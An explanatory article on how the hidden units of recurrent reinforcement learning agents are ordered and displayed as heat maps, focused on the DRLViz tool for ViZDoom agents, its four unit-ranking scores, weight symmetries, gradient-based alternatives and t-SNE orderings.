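# Ordering and displaying the hidden units of recurrent reinforcement learning agents

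## A recurrent agent's memory as a heat map

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward it collects. Many agents also carry a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. Each number in the vector is a unit, and a network that updates the vector at every step is a recurrent network. The units acquire their roles together during training, without anyone assigning them, so a researcher has to study the numbers to work out what an agent has stored.

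A common way to display a recurrent agent's memory is a heat map with one row for each hidden unit, one column for each time step, and colour for the unit's value. The rows start in an arbitrary order, and reordering them changes how much a person can see in the map. The best documented tool for this is DRLViz (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), an interactive display for agents that navigate a 3D video game.

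### Why an agent needs memory

Some tasks need no memory. A chess board shows the whole position, and the best-known programs that learned Atari games from screen images rest on the assumption that the current frame is enough to choose the next action. A maze seen in first person is only partially observable, because walls hide most of it and an item the agent passed ten steps ago is no longer in view. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for an agent to have an internal state in such tasks. Control theory shows that partially observed linear problems require one, and agents with memory do better in practice on robot tasks that use camera images.

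The hidden state supplies this memory through a single repeated update:

h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

Here x_t stands for the features that the network extracts from the observation at step t, and f is the same trained function at every step. In the simplest version, the Elman network, the update is

h_t = σ(W_rec h_(t-1) + W_in x_t + b)

where W_rec and W_in are matrices of trained weights, b is a vector of trained offsets (biases), and σ is a function such as tanh that acts on each unit separately.

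Most agents use a gated version. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU (the name refers to the whole layer), the network computes a candidate value n for each unit, which tanh keeps between -1 and 1, and an update gate z between 0 and 1. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, then sets the new value to (1 - z) times n plus z times the old value. When z is close to 1, the unit keeps its old value almost unchanged, and it can do so for hundreds of steps. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much the old hidden state contributes to the candidate. Since the new value is a weighted average of the candidate and the old value, and the hidden state normally starts at zero, every unit stays between -1 and 1.

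The older long short-term memory (LSTM) layer has more gates and carries two vectors forward, a cell state and a hidden state. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found the cell state easier to work with in *LSTMVis*, their display tool mainly for networks that process text. Either vector can be drawn in much the same way, because each gives one column of numbers per step.

### The DRLViz agent and its tasks

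The agent acts in ViZDoom, a research platform built on the 1990s shooter game Doom. *ViZDoom* (2016) introduced the platform for learning from first-person images. The agent's design comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (2019), in which Beeching, Wolf and colleagues set out to design an agent that a mid-range computer could train within a day.

At each step the agent receives a 112-by-64-pixel image with three colour channels and a 90-degree field of view. Three convolutional layers, which slide small trained filters across the image, reduce it to 32 feature maps of 10 by 4 values. A fully connected layer turns these 1,280 numbers into the feature vector x_t. A GRU with 128 units combines x_t with the previous hidden state to produce a new hidden state, h_t. The last layer converts h_t into probabilities for five actions: forward, left, right, forward-left and forward-right.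 Because this layer receives only h_t, anything the agent remembers from earlier steps can affect its action only through those 128 numbers.

Jaunet and colleagues trained the agent with advantage actor-critic (A2C). The network also estimates future reward, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the estimate and less likely if worse. Sixteen copies of the agent played in parallel, and each action lasted four frames of the game. During training the agent sometimes tried less probable actions to explore. Afterwards it always took the most probable one.

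In the main task, k-items, the agent must collect four objects in a fixed order: a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere (the game's "soul-sphere"). The positions of the walls, objects and agent change with every episode, which is one run from start to success, failure or time limit. The reward is 0.5 for a correct pickup, −0.25 for a pickup out of order, which also ends the episode, and −0.0001 for every step. Beeching and colleagues allowed 2,100 game steps per episode, which gives a limit of 525 steps at four game steps per decision. Jaunet (2022) explains the choice of task in his thesis, *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*. An agent that only has to reach one object can walk up to it as soon as it comes into view, but when the order matters, an agent that passes the blue sphere too early can benefit from remembering where it was.

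The design handles up to about four items. Beeching and colleagues tested the agent on mazes it had not trained on and measured an average return, scaled by the number of items, of 0.93 for two items, 0.86 for four, 0.52 for six and 0.08 for eight. However, Beeching and colleagues trained on 200 million observations and Jaunet and colleagues report only 5 million frames, so the scores may not apply exactly to the latter's agent.

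The other task, "health gathering supreme", comes with ViZDoom. According to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, an acid floor drains the agent's health and medical kits restore part of it. The agent earns 1 point for each tick it survives and loses 100 for dying. The "supreme" version has a more complicated map and vials of poison that the agent should avoid. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) used this task in *RLMViz*, a forerunner of DRLViz, with a larger memory of 512 units. Health runs from 0 to 100, and the episode ends when health reaches 0 or after 525 steps. Jaunet and colleagues consider the task easier than k-items, which is plausible because no pickup depends on what the agent collected before.

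### Stacking the hidden states

To build the heat map, DRLViz writes each hidden state as a column and places the columns side by side in time order. For the k-items agent, this gives a matrix of 128 rows and up to 525 columns, for a maximum of 67,200 cells. Each column holds the whole memory at one moment, and each row holds one unit's values from the start of the episode to the end.

Blue cells are negative, orange cells are positive, and cells near zero fade to grey. Jaunet and colleagues treat values near zero as low activity and values near either extreme as high activity. They kept the sign because some units take both positive and negative values within an episode, and the two may lead to different decisions. Jaunet's simplified online version for lay readers, which has 32 units, shows absolute values on a scale from white to brown. This version is easier to read, but it shows no change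 when a unit jumps from -0.9 to 0.9.

Beeching and colleagues made an earlier plot of this kind for an agent that had to collect either red or green items, depending on the colour of a totem in the middle of the maze. They plotted the hidden state over the first 64 steps and found a large change at step 21, when the totem first came into view. Many units switched on or off together, and Beeching and colleagues compared them to "boolean flags". A flag unit is one that seems to store a yes-or-no fact. A change in many rows at once is visible however the rows are arranged, but a viewer could easily have missed the change if only three of 128 units had switched and their rows were far apart.

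DRLViz links the heat map to other views, since the heat map alone does not show what happened at step 21. Jaunet and colleagues developed these views over seven months and twelve meetings with three experts, who until then had usually recorded videos of their agents and printed out raw values to look for odd ones. A vertical slider on the heat map sets the current step or selects an interval of consecutive steps, and the other views update to match. One plays back the video from the agent's viewpoint, another maps the agent's path, and a stacked chart shows the probabilities of the five actions over time.

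The derived metrics appear below the heat map, on the same time axis. These are labelled quantities computed from the simulator or from the agent's outputs. They record the agent's health, pickups, whether an item is in view and at what angle, how much the agent is turning, and how undecided it is. The user can drag a metric onto the heat map to compare it directly with a row. The measure of indecision equals one minus the variance of the action probabilities, and Jaunet and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. But the variance of five probabilities that sum to one cannot exceed 0.16 (0.2 with the sample formula), so without rescaling even a fully decided agent scores at least 0.8.

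The remaining view uses t-SNE to plot each time step as a dot on a plane, placing dots close together when the agent's whole memory was in a similar state. The user can draw a loop around a cluster to pick out those steps in the heat map. Experts later rated this view the most useful, but it only compares columns and doesn't help with the rows.

### Why the row order carries no meaning

DRLViz first shows the units in the order the network stores them, which Jaunet and colleagues note has "no particular semantic". Swapping two units, say 5 and 90, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's computation exactly the same, because the rest of the network adds up the same contributions in a different order.

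For a whole rearrangement, let P be the permutation matrix that shuffles the units. In the Elman network, replace W_rec by P W_rec P⁻¹, W_in by P W_in and b by P b. If the shuffled network enters a step with P h_(t-1) where the original has h_(t-1), it computes

σ(P W_rec P⁻¹ P h_(t-1) + P W_in x_t + P b) = P σ(W_rec h_(t-1) + W_in x_t + b) = P h_t

P can move outside σ because σ acts on each unit separately. Both networks start from a hidden state of zeros, which shuffling doesn't change, so the relation holds at every step. Replacing the last layer's weights W_out with W_out P⁻¹ undoes the shuffle. The action probabilities are then identical, and the agent makes the same move and receives the same next image. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for recurrent policies with several layers.

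Gated layers work the same way, but more matrices must be reordered together. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what must be reordered in an LSTM: the rows of its four input matrices and four recurrent matrices, the entries of all eight bias vectors, the columns of the recurrent matrices, and the columns of the next layer's input matrices. Reordering only some of these generally produces a different network. A GRU has three input matrices and three recurrent matrices instead of four of each. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) says that hidden units have "no canonical ordering".

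A memory of 128 units has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible row orders, all describing the same agent. The order on the screen is arbitrary because it results from the random weights with which training began. Row 40 of one agent therefore does not correspond to row 40 of another, even if both learned the same task from the same data. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to merge separately trained robot controllers, because plain averaging of the weights combines unrelated units. Within a single agent, unit 40 is the same unit in every episode, and DRLViz keeps a chosen order from one episode to the next until the user changes it.

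The colours are partly arbitrary as well. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) shows for networks without recurrence that, since tanh(-a) = -tanh(a), flipping the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The argument carries over to a GRU. Flipping the sign of the weights that produce a unit's candidate value, and of all the weights that read the unit, turns its row from blue to orange without changing the agent's behaviour. A difference in colour between two rows may therefore reflect only this choice of sign, although a change of colour within a row still shows that the unit's value changed.

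The columns must stay in time order, and the rows cannot be replaced by arbitrary mixtures of rows. Wang and colleagues note that a purely linear network would allow any invertible mixing of its units, but one with a nonlinear σ generally would not. This gives some reason to study single units, since the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

An ordering rearranges the rows without changing their values, so it adds no information about the agent. Anyone who keeps the row numbers can undo it. But it affects how easily a viewer can spot patterns. Two units with the same time course look like a single band when their rows are adjacent, but like unrelated specks when 85 rows lie between them. DRLViz offers several orderings in a drop-down menu, most of them based on a score computed for each unit.

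### Lines instead of rows, and the size of the screen

Strobelt and colleagues responded to the same symmetry by dropping heat maps, which they had tried in an early prototype. They objected that the format stresses the relation between vertically adjacent units, which the network does not use, and they considered colour a poor way to show exact values. Their tool, LSTMVis, instead draws each unit as a line whose height gives the unit's value at each time step. All the lines share one plot, so there is no row order to misread. To pick out units, the user selects a stretch of text and sets a threshold, and the tool highlights the units that stay above the threshold throughout. Even so, Strobelt and colleagues found that a memory of more than 500 units becomes hard to analyse as a whole.

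Jaunet and colleagues knew this design but kept the coloured rows, because they wanted users to spot trends across a dense display and to line up the memory with the derived metrics beneath it. They put the display's limit at roughly 1,000 units and 1,200 steps, because beyond that a cell is smaller than a pixel and the user has to zoom. The 128-unit and 512-unit agents both fit, but larger memories are likely, since, as Jaunet observes, experts tend to choose a generous size so that memory does not limit the agent. Ordering matters more past the display's limit, because several neighbouring units then have to share one line of pixels.

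## Ordering units by a score

A score ordering computes one number for each unit and sorts the rows by it. DRLViz offers four scores: ACTIVATION, CHANGE, STABLE and SIMILAR. Each depends only on the unit's own time course, not on the other units or the agent's actions. The scores are therefore easy to compute, but they don't directly measure whether a unit matters to a decision.

### The four scores in DRLViz

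Let h_(t,i) be the value of unit i at step t of an episode with n steps. Three of the formulas in Jaunet's thesis are:

ACTIVATION(i) = Σ |h_(t,i)|, summed over steps 1 to n

CHANGE(i) = Σ |h_(t,i) - h_(t+1,i)|, summed over steps 1 to n - 1

STABLE(i) = 1 / CHANGE(i)

ACTIVATION adds up the unit's distance from zero at every step, so a row that stays dark blue or dark orange scores high. CHANGE adds up how much the unit's value changes from each step to the next. STABLE reverses the CHANGE order, putting the steadiest units first. Since the value of a GRU unit stays between -1 and 1, ACTIVATION cannot exceed 525 in a 525-step episode, and CHANGE cannot exceed 1,048.

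SIMILAR needs an interval that the user has selected, for example the steps at which an item is in view:

SIMILAR(i) = |mean of h_(t,i) over the episode - mean of h_(t,i) over the interval|

Despite the score's name, a unit scores high if its average value during the interval is unusual for that unit.

The user can apply an ordering to the whole episode or to an interval. DRLViz keeps the order when the user opens another episode, so the top row may not have the highest score in that episode.

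All four formulas take absolute values, so flipping a unit's sign doesn't change its score. Shuffling the stored rows doesn't change it either. Two copies of an agent that differ only in these arbitrary choices therefore give the same ordering, apart from ties.

Jaunet describes the units that ACTIVATION puts first as those "most involved in decisions", and suggests that CHANGE may highlight the units the network uses most. These two guesses about which units are important can contradict each other completely.

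### Five units over six steps

Suppose an episode lasts six steps and an item is in view at steps 4 to 6. Five invented units have these time courses and scores:

| Unit | Values at steps 1 to 6 | ACTIVATION | CHANGE | STABLE | SIMILAR, steps 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.4 | 0 | 1/0 | 0 |
| B | -0.8, -0.8, -0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
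| C | 0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/0 | 0 |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

B is the flag unit, which switches from negative to positive when the item appears and holds the new value. Ordering the units by ACTIVATION gives A, B, C, E, D. A, in the top row, has the same value at every step, so this episode provides no evidence that A is related to the item.

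CHANGE orders the units C, B, E, with A and D tied for last. C comes first because it alternates at every step, whether or not the item is in view. A ranked first under ACTIVATION but now ties with D, which stayed at zero throughout.

Computing STABLE for A and D requires dividing by zero. If the program treats the result as infinity, both come first, followed by E, B and C. Sorting CHANGE from lowest to highest gives the same order without the division. In a real network, a unit seldom keeps exactly the same value for a whole episode, but a unit that does almost nothing still ranks beside one that steadily holds a large value.

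SIMILAR is the only one of the four that puts B first. B averages 0 over the episode and 0.8 over steps 4 to 6, a gap of 0.8. C follows with 0.17, then E with 0.12, and A and D tie at zero. C ranks second only because the interval is three steps long. Its values alternate, so they cancel out over four steps but not over three, and its score over steps 3 to 6 is zero.

The choice of interval affects CHANGE and STABLE even more. B doesn't change within steps 4 to 6, because it switched between steps 3 and 4, so CHANGE over that interval ranks C first and E second, with A, B and D tied at zero. Starting the interval at step 3 includes the switch and raises B's score to 1.6. An interval meant to capture a flag unit's switch should therefore start shortly before it.

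By contrast, STABLE ranks A, B and D joint first over steps 4 to 6, so it finds the flag unit but also every unit that was constant anyway. This may help explain why two of the three experts who tried DRLViz favoured STABLE for selected intervals. High scores on both STABLE and SIMILAR over the same interval are better evidence of a flag than a high score on either alone, and only B has both in the example.

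### Drift, jitter and brief activity

CHANGE does not distinguish a sudden switch from a slow drift. If a unit rises from -0.8 to 0.8 without falling at any step, its moves add up to 1.6, whether the rise takes one step or a hundred. A flag unit and a unit that slowly tracks time can therefore have the same score. The largest single move would separate them, since it is 1.6 for the sudden switch and 0.016 for an even rise over a hundred steps.

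Small fluctuations are a bigger problem in long episodes. A unit that changes by 0.004 at every step of a 525-step episode has a CHANGE score of about 2.1, while a single switch adds at most 2, for a jump from -1 to 1. The agent sees a new image at every step, so constant small movements are likely, and a clean flag unit may end up far down the list. C is a small example of this.

ACTIVATION similarly favours duration over strength. A unit that reaches 0.9 for eight steps and is zero otherwise scores 7.2 over the episode, while a unit that stays at 0.02 throughout scores 10.5. Units that respond to rare events therefore rank low unless the user first selects an interval around the event. ACTIVATION also treats zero as the absence of a signal, although a unit that is normally at 0.6 and drops to zero when an item appears carries as much information about the item as one that rises from zero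 to 0.6.

SIMILAR can also give a high score to a unit that is only drifting. A unit that rises evenly from -0.8 to 0.8 over a 525-step episode averages zero overall and about 0.73 over the last 50 steps. If the user selects those steps because an item was in view, the unit scores about as high as a flag unit that stays at 0 until the item appears and then jumps to 0.8. Selecting a second interval, early in the episode, when the same item was in view would expose the difference. SIMILAR gives a low score to a unit that swings between positive and negative values only while the item is in view, because the unit's average stays near zero.

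### Conflicting descriptions of SIMILAR

Jaunet describes SIMILAR in three inconsistent ways. His formula compares the interval with the whole episode, but the wording beside it in the same table compares the interval with the steps outside it. In the text, he writes that SIMILAR shows units with "constant activations during selected intervals", which is closer to what STABLE does.

The difference between the formula and the table's wording turns out to be harmless. If the interval covers k of the episode's n steps, the episode's mean is a weighted average:

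mean over episode = (k/n) × mean inside + (1 - k/n) × mean outside

Subtracting the mean inside the interval gives

SIMILAR(i) = (1 - k/n) × |mean inside - mean outside|

The factor 1 - k/n is the same for every unit, so both versions put the units in the same order. For B, the means inside and outside the interval are 0.8 and -0.8. They differ by 1.6, and half of that is the 0.8 in the table. Scores from intervals of different lengths are not directly comparable because the factor shrinks as the interval grows.

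The running text, however, describes an ordering by constancy, which would place A, B and D together at the top because all three are constant during steps 4 to 6. The published examples fit the formula better, because the units that Jaunet and his co-authors found with SIMILAR changed markedly around the events of interest.

The printed formula also has some slips. Both sums stop one step short of the number Jaunet divides by, the second sum starts at step 1 instead of at the start of the interval, and its unit subscript changes from i to j. Stopping short matters little over 525 steps but more over a short interval. For example, a unit that stays at 0.9 should score zero, but it would score about 0.09 over a ten-step interval.

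A researcher can avoid these ambiguities by computing the score independently. The data file that DRLViz reads contains one list of unit values for each step, and all four scores can be computed from these lists in a few lines of code. Jaunet and colleagues also released a script, reduce.py, that lets the user choose an order and the number of units to keep. The user then loads the result into the display.

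### Three uses on a 512-unit agent

The first version of the DRLViz paper gives three examples of how an analyst might use the orderings. Jaunet and colleagues used the health gathering agent, which has 512 units and, in this version, eight actions, including backward moves. The agent loses 8 points of health every 8 steps, gains 20 from a medical kit and loses 30 from a vial of poison. It needs about 22 kits to last 525 steps, so it mostly looks for kits.

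In the first example, the analyst sorted the units by ACTIVATION over a whole episode. Fewer than 50 of the 512 units were highly active throughout. The rest stayed grey or darkened only for short stretches of about 2 to 8 steps. Jaunet and colleagues give no threshold for "highly active", so the count is a visual judgement from one episode.

The analyst then zooms in on the top rows and drags over them a derived metric that records whether a medical kit is in view. Some units are blue when a kit is in view and grey otherwise, except for five steps when they stay grey even though a kit is in view. DRLViz can also display a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the network. The map does not highlight the kit during those five steps, and once it does, the units turn blue. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the agent had not detected the kit until then.

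This is a sensible hypothesis, and the match between the two views gives it some support. ACTIVATION put these units at the top because kits are in view for much of the episode, but the analyst had to compare the rows with the metric to find the link with kits. A unit that responded just as reliably to something rare would have been much harder to find this way.

In the second example, the analyst started from the agent's path and selected a part of the map where the agent had three kits in view, each reachable within eight steps, but turned left towards kits it could not see. Sorting by SIMILAR over that interval brought up two units that changed with the direction of the agent's turns. One was blue for left and orange for right, and the other had the colours reversed. Since the sign of a unit is arbitrary, the two rows may well carry the same information. Two other units were orange when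 the agent had to choose between kits in opposite directions, or lined itself up with one kit while others were in view. Jaunet and colleagues propose that the agent could link actions to kits that were no longer visible.

The evidence for this is weaker than in the first example. A unit that follows left and right turns may reflect the action the agent is about to take, which the agent could choose from the current image alone. Showing that the agent remembered the kits outside its view would require comparing episodes in which it had seen them before with episodes in which it had not.

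In the third example, the analyst asks why the agent sometimes dies from poison, which happened in only two episodes. In one of these, the analyst selects the interval when the agent picked up three vials and sorts the units by SIMILAR. The unit in the top row was light orange for most of the episode, turned blue when the agent picked up poison, and then faded through grey back to orange. Jaunet and colleagues interpret it as a record of the agent's health, even though the agent never receives its health as an input.

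The unit broke this pattern once. It did not turn blue when the agent picked up the second-to-last vial, although the agent's health was below 20. The video showed the agent trying to dodge the vial and losing sight of it just before contact. The agent picked up the last vial 20 steps later and died. Jaunet and colleagues infer that it had treated the earlier vial as avoided and therefore overestimated its health.

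More simply, the unit may record a recent, visible encounter with poison. Its gradual return to orange fits this reading at least as well, since the acid floor keeps draining health while the colour returns. If the unit recorded health, it should also jump upwards at every medical kit, but Jaunet and colleagues describe only the drops. Plotting the unit against the health metric over many episodes would help decide between the two readings.

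### Activation size against gradients

Sorting by ACTIVATION assumes that a large value means a large influence. The main alternative is the gradient, which measures how much the probability of an action would change if a unit's value changed slightly. In his thesis, Jaunet defends using activation size with one argument about training and another about time.

The training argument is that common methods such as weight decay, dropout and batch normalization make it very unlikely for an unused unit to take large values. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all weights slightly at each update. If no other part of the network uses a unit, nothing in training counteracts the shrinking, and the weights that drive the unit fade until its value is close to zero. The argument is plausible for networks trained with these methods. But Jaunet's description of the agent's training covers the optimizer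 (RMSProp), the learning rate (0.0007), the discount on future reward (0.99) and the update schedule, and mentions none of the three methods.

Even a unit that the network does use can have little direct effect on the action. The last layer computes a score for each action a by multiplying each unit's value by an output weight and adding up the results, so unit i contributes

W_(a,i) × h_(t,i)

A softmax function then turns the five scores into probabilities. Suppose A, at 0.9, has an output weight of 0.01 for "left" and zero for the other actions. It adds 0.009 to the score for "left", which raises the odds of turning left by less than 1%. If E, at 0.7, has a weight of 2 for "left", it adds 1.4 and makes the odds about four times as high. Yet ACTIVATION ranks A far above E. Softmax depends only on differences between the scores, so a unit with the same output weight for all five actions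 has no direct effect on the probabilities, however large its value.

He, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DynamicsExplorer*, raise this objection to heat maps of raw hidden states in general. They argue that treating every unit equally, regardless of its contribution to the actions, can hide important data and lead to imprecise findings. Their agent uses a robot arm to tilt a circular maze and roll a ball to the centre. It has an LSTM layer with 256 units and can choose one of four tilts or do nothing.

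He and colleagues first collect the hidden states from 120 test episodes, which combine 12 starting positions of the ball with 10 levels of friction. They then apply principal component analysis, which replaces the units with weighted mixtures of units, called components, and sorts these by how much of the variance in the data each explains. The heat map shows the components that together explain more than 90% of the variance. To find what component j contributes to the actions, they set all other components to zero, convert the result back to the original 256 units and multiply by the output weights:

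c_j = h'(j) M⁻¹ W

Here h'(j) is the hidden state with only component j left, M is the matrix that turned units into components, and W has one row per unit and one column per action. The result is one number for each action, and the user can display these contributions instead of the raw values.

This repairs the link to the actions, but each row is now a mixture of up to 256 units, so a viewer can no longer point to a single flag unit. He and colleagues also sort the rows by variance rather than contribution, so a component with a large effect on the actions can still appear low in the map. One advantage of variance over ACTIVATION as a score is that it ignores constant values. For the five invented units, the variance is 0.64 for B, 0.25 for C, 0.07 for E and zero for A and D, which puts the flag unit first without selecting an interval. A's low rank matters little, because if A has the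 value 0.9 in every episode, its direct effect on the actions is the same as that of a fixed offset in the last layer.

Gradients take the output weights into account, but they have weaknesses of their own. For a softmax layer, the gradient of the probability p_a with respect to unit i is

p_a × (W_(a,i) - Σ p_b W_(b,i)), with the sum over all actions b

When the agent is almost certain of its action, the gradient is close to zero for every unit. If a unit has an output weight of 2 for "left" and zero for the other actions, its gradient is 0.5 when the probability of "left" is 0.5, but only about 0.02 when it is 0.99. The units that made the agent certain would then seem unimportant. The formula also doesn't contain the unit's own value, so a unit at zero, such as D, can have a large gradient. The gradient measures how sensitive the action is to a unit, while the product of value and output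 weight measures what the unit contributes at that step.

Jaunet argues that gradients suit the analysis of single decisions, whereas DRLViz is meant for whole episodes. A unit with tiny output weights may still matter, because it can influence other units through the recurrent weights and so affect an action many steps later. Gradients can in principle capture this delayed influence, but they tend to shrink as they are propagated back through time. In a GRU, the part of the gradient that passes through a unit's own stored value is multiplied at each step by z, the value of the unit's update gate. After 100 steps, about 37% of that part is left if z stays at 0.99, and less than 0.003% if z stays at 0.9.

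Jaunet also cites Karpathy and colleagues, who studied LSTMs that process text and observed a pattern that lasted longer than the stretch of text over which training passed gradients back. The k-items agent may be in a similar position, since its training updated the network every 128 steps and an episode can last 525. This limit applies only to training, so an analyst can compute gradients over a longer stretch once the agent is trained, but whether they are still large enough to be useful depends on the network.

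Jaunet accepts that showing both activations and gradients would be a solution, but leaves open how to do so without making the tool too hard to use. The row order alone could be modestly improved by sorting units by the average size of their contribution to the output, after subtracting each unit's mean weight over the five actions from its output weights. This needs only the recorded hidden states and the last layer's weights, and it would move units with large activations but weak connections to the output down the list. Units that act only through other units would still rank low, and finding them requires changing units while the agent runs.

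### Sorting and perturbation in DRLIVE

*Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DRLIVE, a tool for studying recurrent agents that play Atari games. It combines sorting the hidden units with experiments on the agent's input. A single game screen shows where things are but not how they are moving, and the recurrent layer can supply their motion from earlier screens.

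DRLIVE gives the user a visual summary of long episodes and then sorts the units of the hidden state and the cell state by a metric the user chooses, so that units with an interpretable role are easier to find. DRLViz also lets the user switch between several scores. Including the cell state makes it harder to choose a score, because an LSTM's hidden state stays between -1 and 1 but its cell state has no such limit. A sum of absolute values like ACTIVATION would favour cell-state units that accumulate large numbers, so it would not allow a fair comparison between the two vectors.

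The larger difference from the DRLViz examples is that a DRLIVE user who has found a promising unit can then perturb the agent's input interactively and examine how the network responds. In a game with a ball, for instance, the user could alter the ball in the screen image and check whether a unit that seems to follow the ball changes its value. If the value doesn't change, the apparent link was probably a coincidence, or the unit was following something else that moved at the same time.

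The same method could test the units that turned blue when a medical kit was in view. In a recorded episode, a kit in view tends to coincide with other things, such as the agent moving straight ahead or having just finished a turn. Erasing only the kit from the image would show whether the units respond to the kit or to something that coincides with it. To test a unit that stores a memory, the analyst has to change the image at the step when the agent first saw the item, then run the network forward to see whether the unit's later values differ.

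Wang and colleagues report that studies with several deep learning experts confirmed the tool's usefulness. Perturbing the input gives better evidence of what a unit responds to than the unit's rank or colour does. However, a unit can respond reliably to the ball without affecting the agent's next move.

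## Ordering units by similarity: projections and clustering

A score does not show which units behave alike. In the five-unit example, A and D tie on CHANGE, although A stays at 0.9 and D stays at zero. A projection ordering compares the units and places them on a line so that those with similar time courses are close together. DRLViz offers one in the same menu as its four scores, using t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a method best known for two-dimensional plots.

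### How t-SNE puts units on a line

DRLViz plots each time step as a point, so a 525-step episode gives t-SNE 525 points with 128 coordinates each. To order the units, it makes each unit a point, which gives 128 points with 525 coordinates each. Two points are close if their units had similar values throughout the episode. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) instead plots a dot for each unit at each time step and stage of training. This shows how a network develops but gives no order for the rows of a heat map.

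The ordering starts from the distance d_ij between the time courses of units i and j, normally the square root of the summed squared differences over all steps. The remaining formulas follow Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*. First, the program turns the distances into neighbour probabilities:

p_(j|i) = exp(-d_ij² / 2s_i²) / Σ exp(-d_ik² / 2s_i²), summed over all units k except i

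p_ij = (p_(j|i) + p_(i|j)) / 2N

Here N is the number of units and s_i is a width that differs from unit to unit. The user chooses a perplexity, and the program adjusts each s_i until the probabilities for unit i have that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. If ten units had a probability of 0.1 each and all others had zero, the perplexity would be 10. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) describes perplexity as a smooth count of effective neighbours and gives 5 to 50 as the usual range. At a perplexity of 50, each unit in a memory of 128 effectively has more than a third of the memory as neighbours.

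For B, the flag unit, a width of 1 gives neighbour probabilities of 0.51 for E, 0.37 for D, 0.08 for C and 0.03 for A. Their perplexity is 2.8.

Each unit also has a position y_i on the line, which is random at first or comes from a simpler method. The positions define a second set of probabilities:

q_ij = (1 + (y_i - y_j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + (y_k - y_l)²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs of different units

The program then moves the positions to bring the q_ij closer to the p_ij. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

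KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Because p_ij multiplies each term, separating two similar units adds a lot to the divergence, while getting the distance between two dissimilar units wrong adds little. At each iteration, every y_i takes a small step against the gradient, which is

4 Σ (p_ij - q_ij) (y_i - y_j) / (1 + (y_i - y_j)²), summed over all other units j

Two units attract each other if p_ij is larger than q_ij and repel each other if it is smaller. Once the positions settle, sorting the units by y_i gives the row order.

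### The handwriting network

Jaunet and colleagues took the idea from *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* (Carter, Ha and colleagues, 2016). That paper visualises an LSTM with 500 units that generates pen strokes. In its heat map, each row is a unit and each column is a short line segment of the handwriting. Clicking on a row colours the strokes by that unit's value. With the rows in their original order, a reader might pick out one or two interesting ones. Carter and colleagues suspected that units work in groups, so they sorted the rows with one-dimensional t-SNE.

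Several groups then became visible. Units 11 to 70, near the top, responded to slightly different directions and curvatures of the pen's path. Those below row 427 were related to lifting the pen, and unit 494 seemed to predict whether a lift was about to happen. Units in between followed the pen's horizontal position (around row 136), vertical position (around row 236) and position within a word (row 242). Carter and colleagues identified these roles by looking at the coloured strokes and did not measure how well each unit predicted a pen lift or a position, so the groups are plausible visual interpretations.

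Carter and colleagues needed two adjustments to get a good result. They flipped the sign of every unit whose values were mostly negative, and they replaced the plain distance, which is too sensitive to small shifts in timing. For example, if a copy of B switches one step later than B, the two differ by 1.6 at a single step, so their distance is 1.6. This is almost as large as the distance of 1.79 between B and the nearly inactive unit E. Averaging each value with its two neighbours in time cuts the distance between B and its delayed copy to 0.92.

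Carter and colleagues got good results from blurring of this kind and from a blurred Sobolev metric, which compares step-to-step changes as well as values and so encourages sharp changes to line up. The published order uses a third metric, based on percentiles of a unit's activity in a neighbourhood, which worked slightly better. In an agent's memory, blurring may remove real signal along with the noise. For example, it shrinks the activity of a unit like C, which alternates between 0.5 and -0.5, to about a third of its size.

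### How absolute values hide a flag unit

Flipping a unit's sign is legitimate because the sign is arbitrary. For a GRU in PyTorch's form, the candidate values are

n = tanh(W_n x + b_n + r ⊙ (U_n h + c_n))

where h is the previous hidden state, r is the reset gate and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. Let S be a diagonal matrix with -1 for the units to flip and 1 for the rest. Replace W_n by S W_n, b_n by S b_n, U_n by S U_n S and c_n by S c_n, and let the network start the step from S h instead of h. Since S S is the identity matrix and tanh(-a) = -tanh(a), the new candidate is

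tanh(S W_n x + S b_n + r ⊙ (S U_n S S h + S c_n)) = S n

The gates and the last layer also take the hidden state as input. Multiplying their hidden-state weights by S cancels the flip, so the gates and the action probabilities stay the same. The new hidden state mixes S n and S h in the same proportions as before, so it is S times the original. A memory of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ such sign patterns, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and they all describe the same agent.

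Two flag units that store the same fact may therefore have opposite signs, one blue where the other is orange, and a plain distance would put them far apart. To avoid this, DRLViz applies t-SNE to absolute values, which removes the sign at every step. Flipping a whole unit removes only its arbitrary overall sign and keeps its sign changes between steps. The table compares the distances under the two treatments. The last column uses whichever sign of the second unit brings it closer to the first.

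| Pair | With signs | Absolute values | Whole unit flipped if closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and its mirror image | 3.92 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2.95 | 0.24 | 2.95 |
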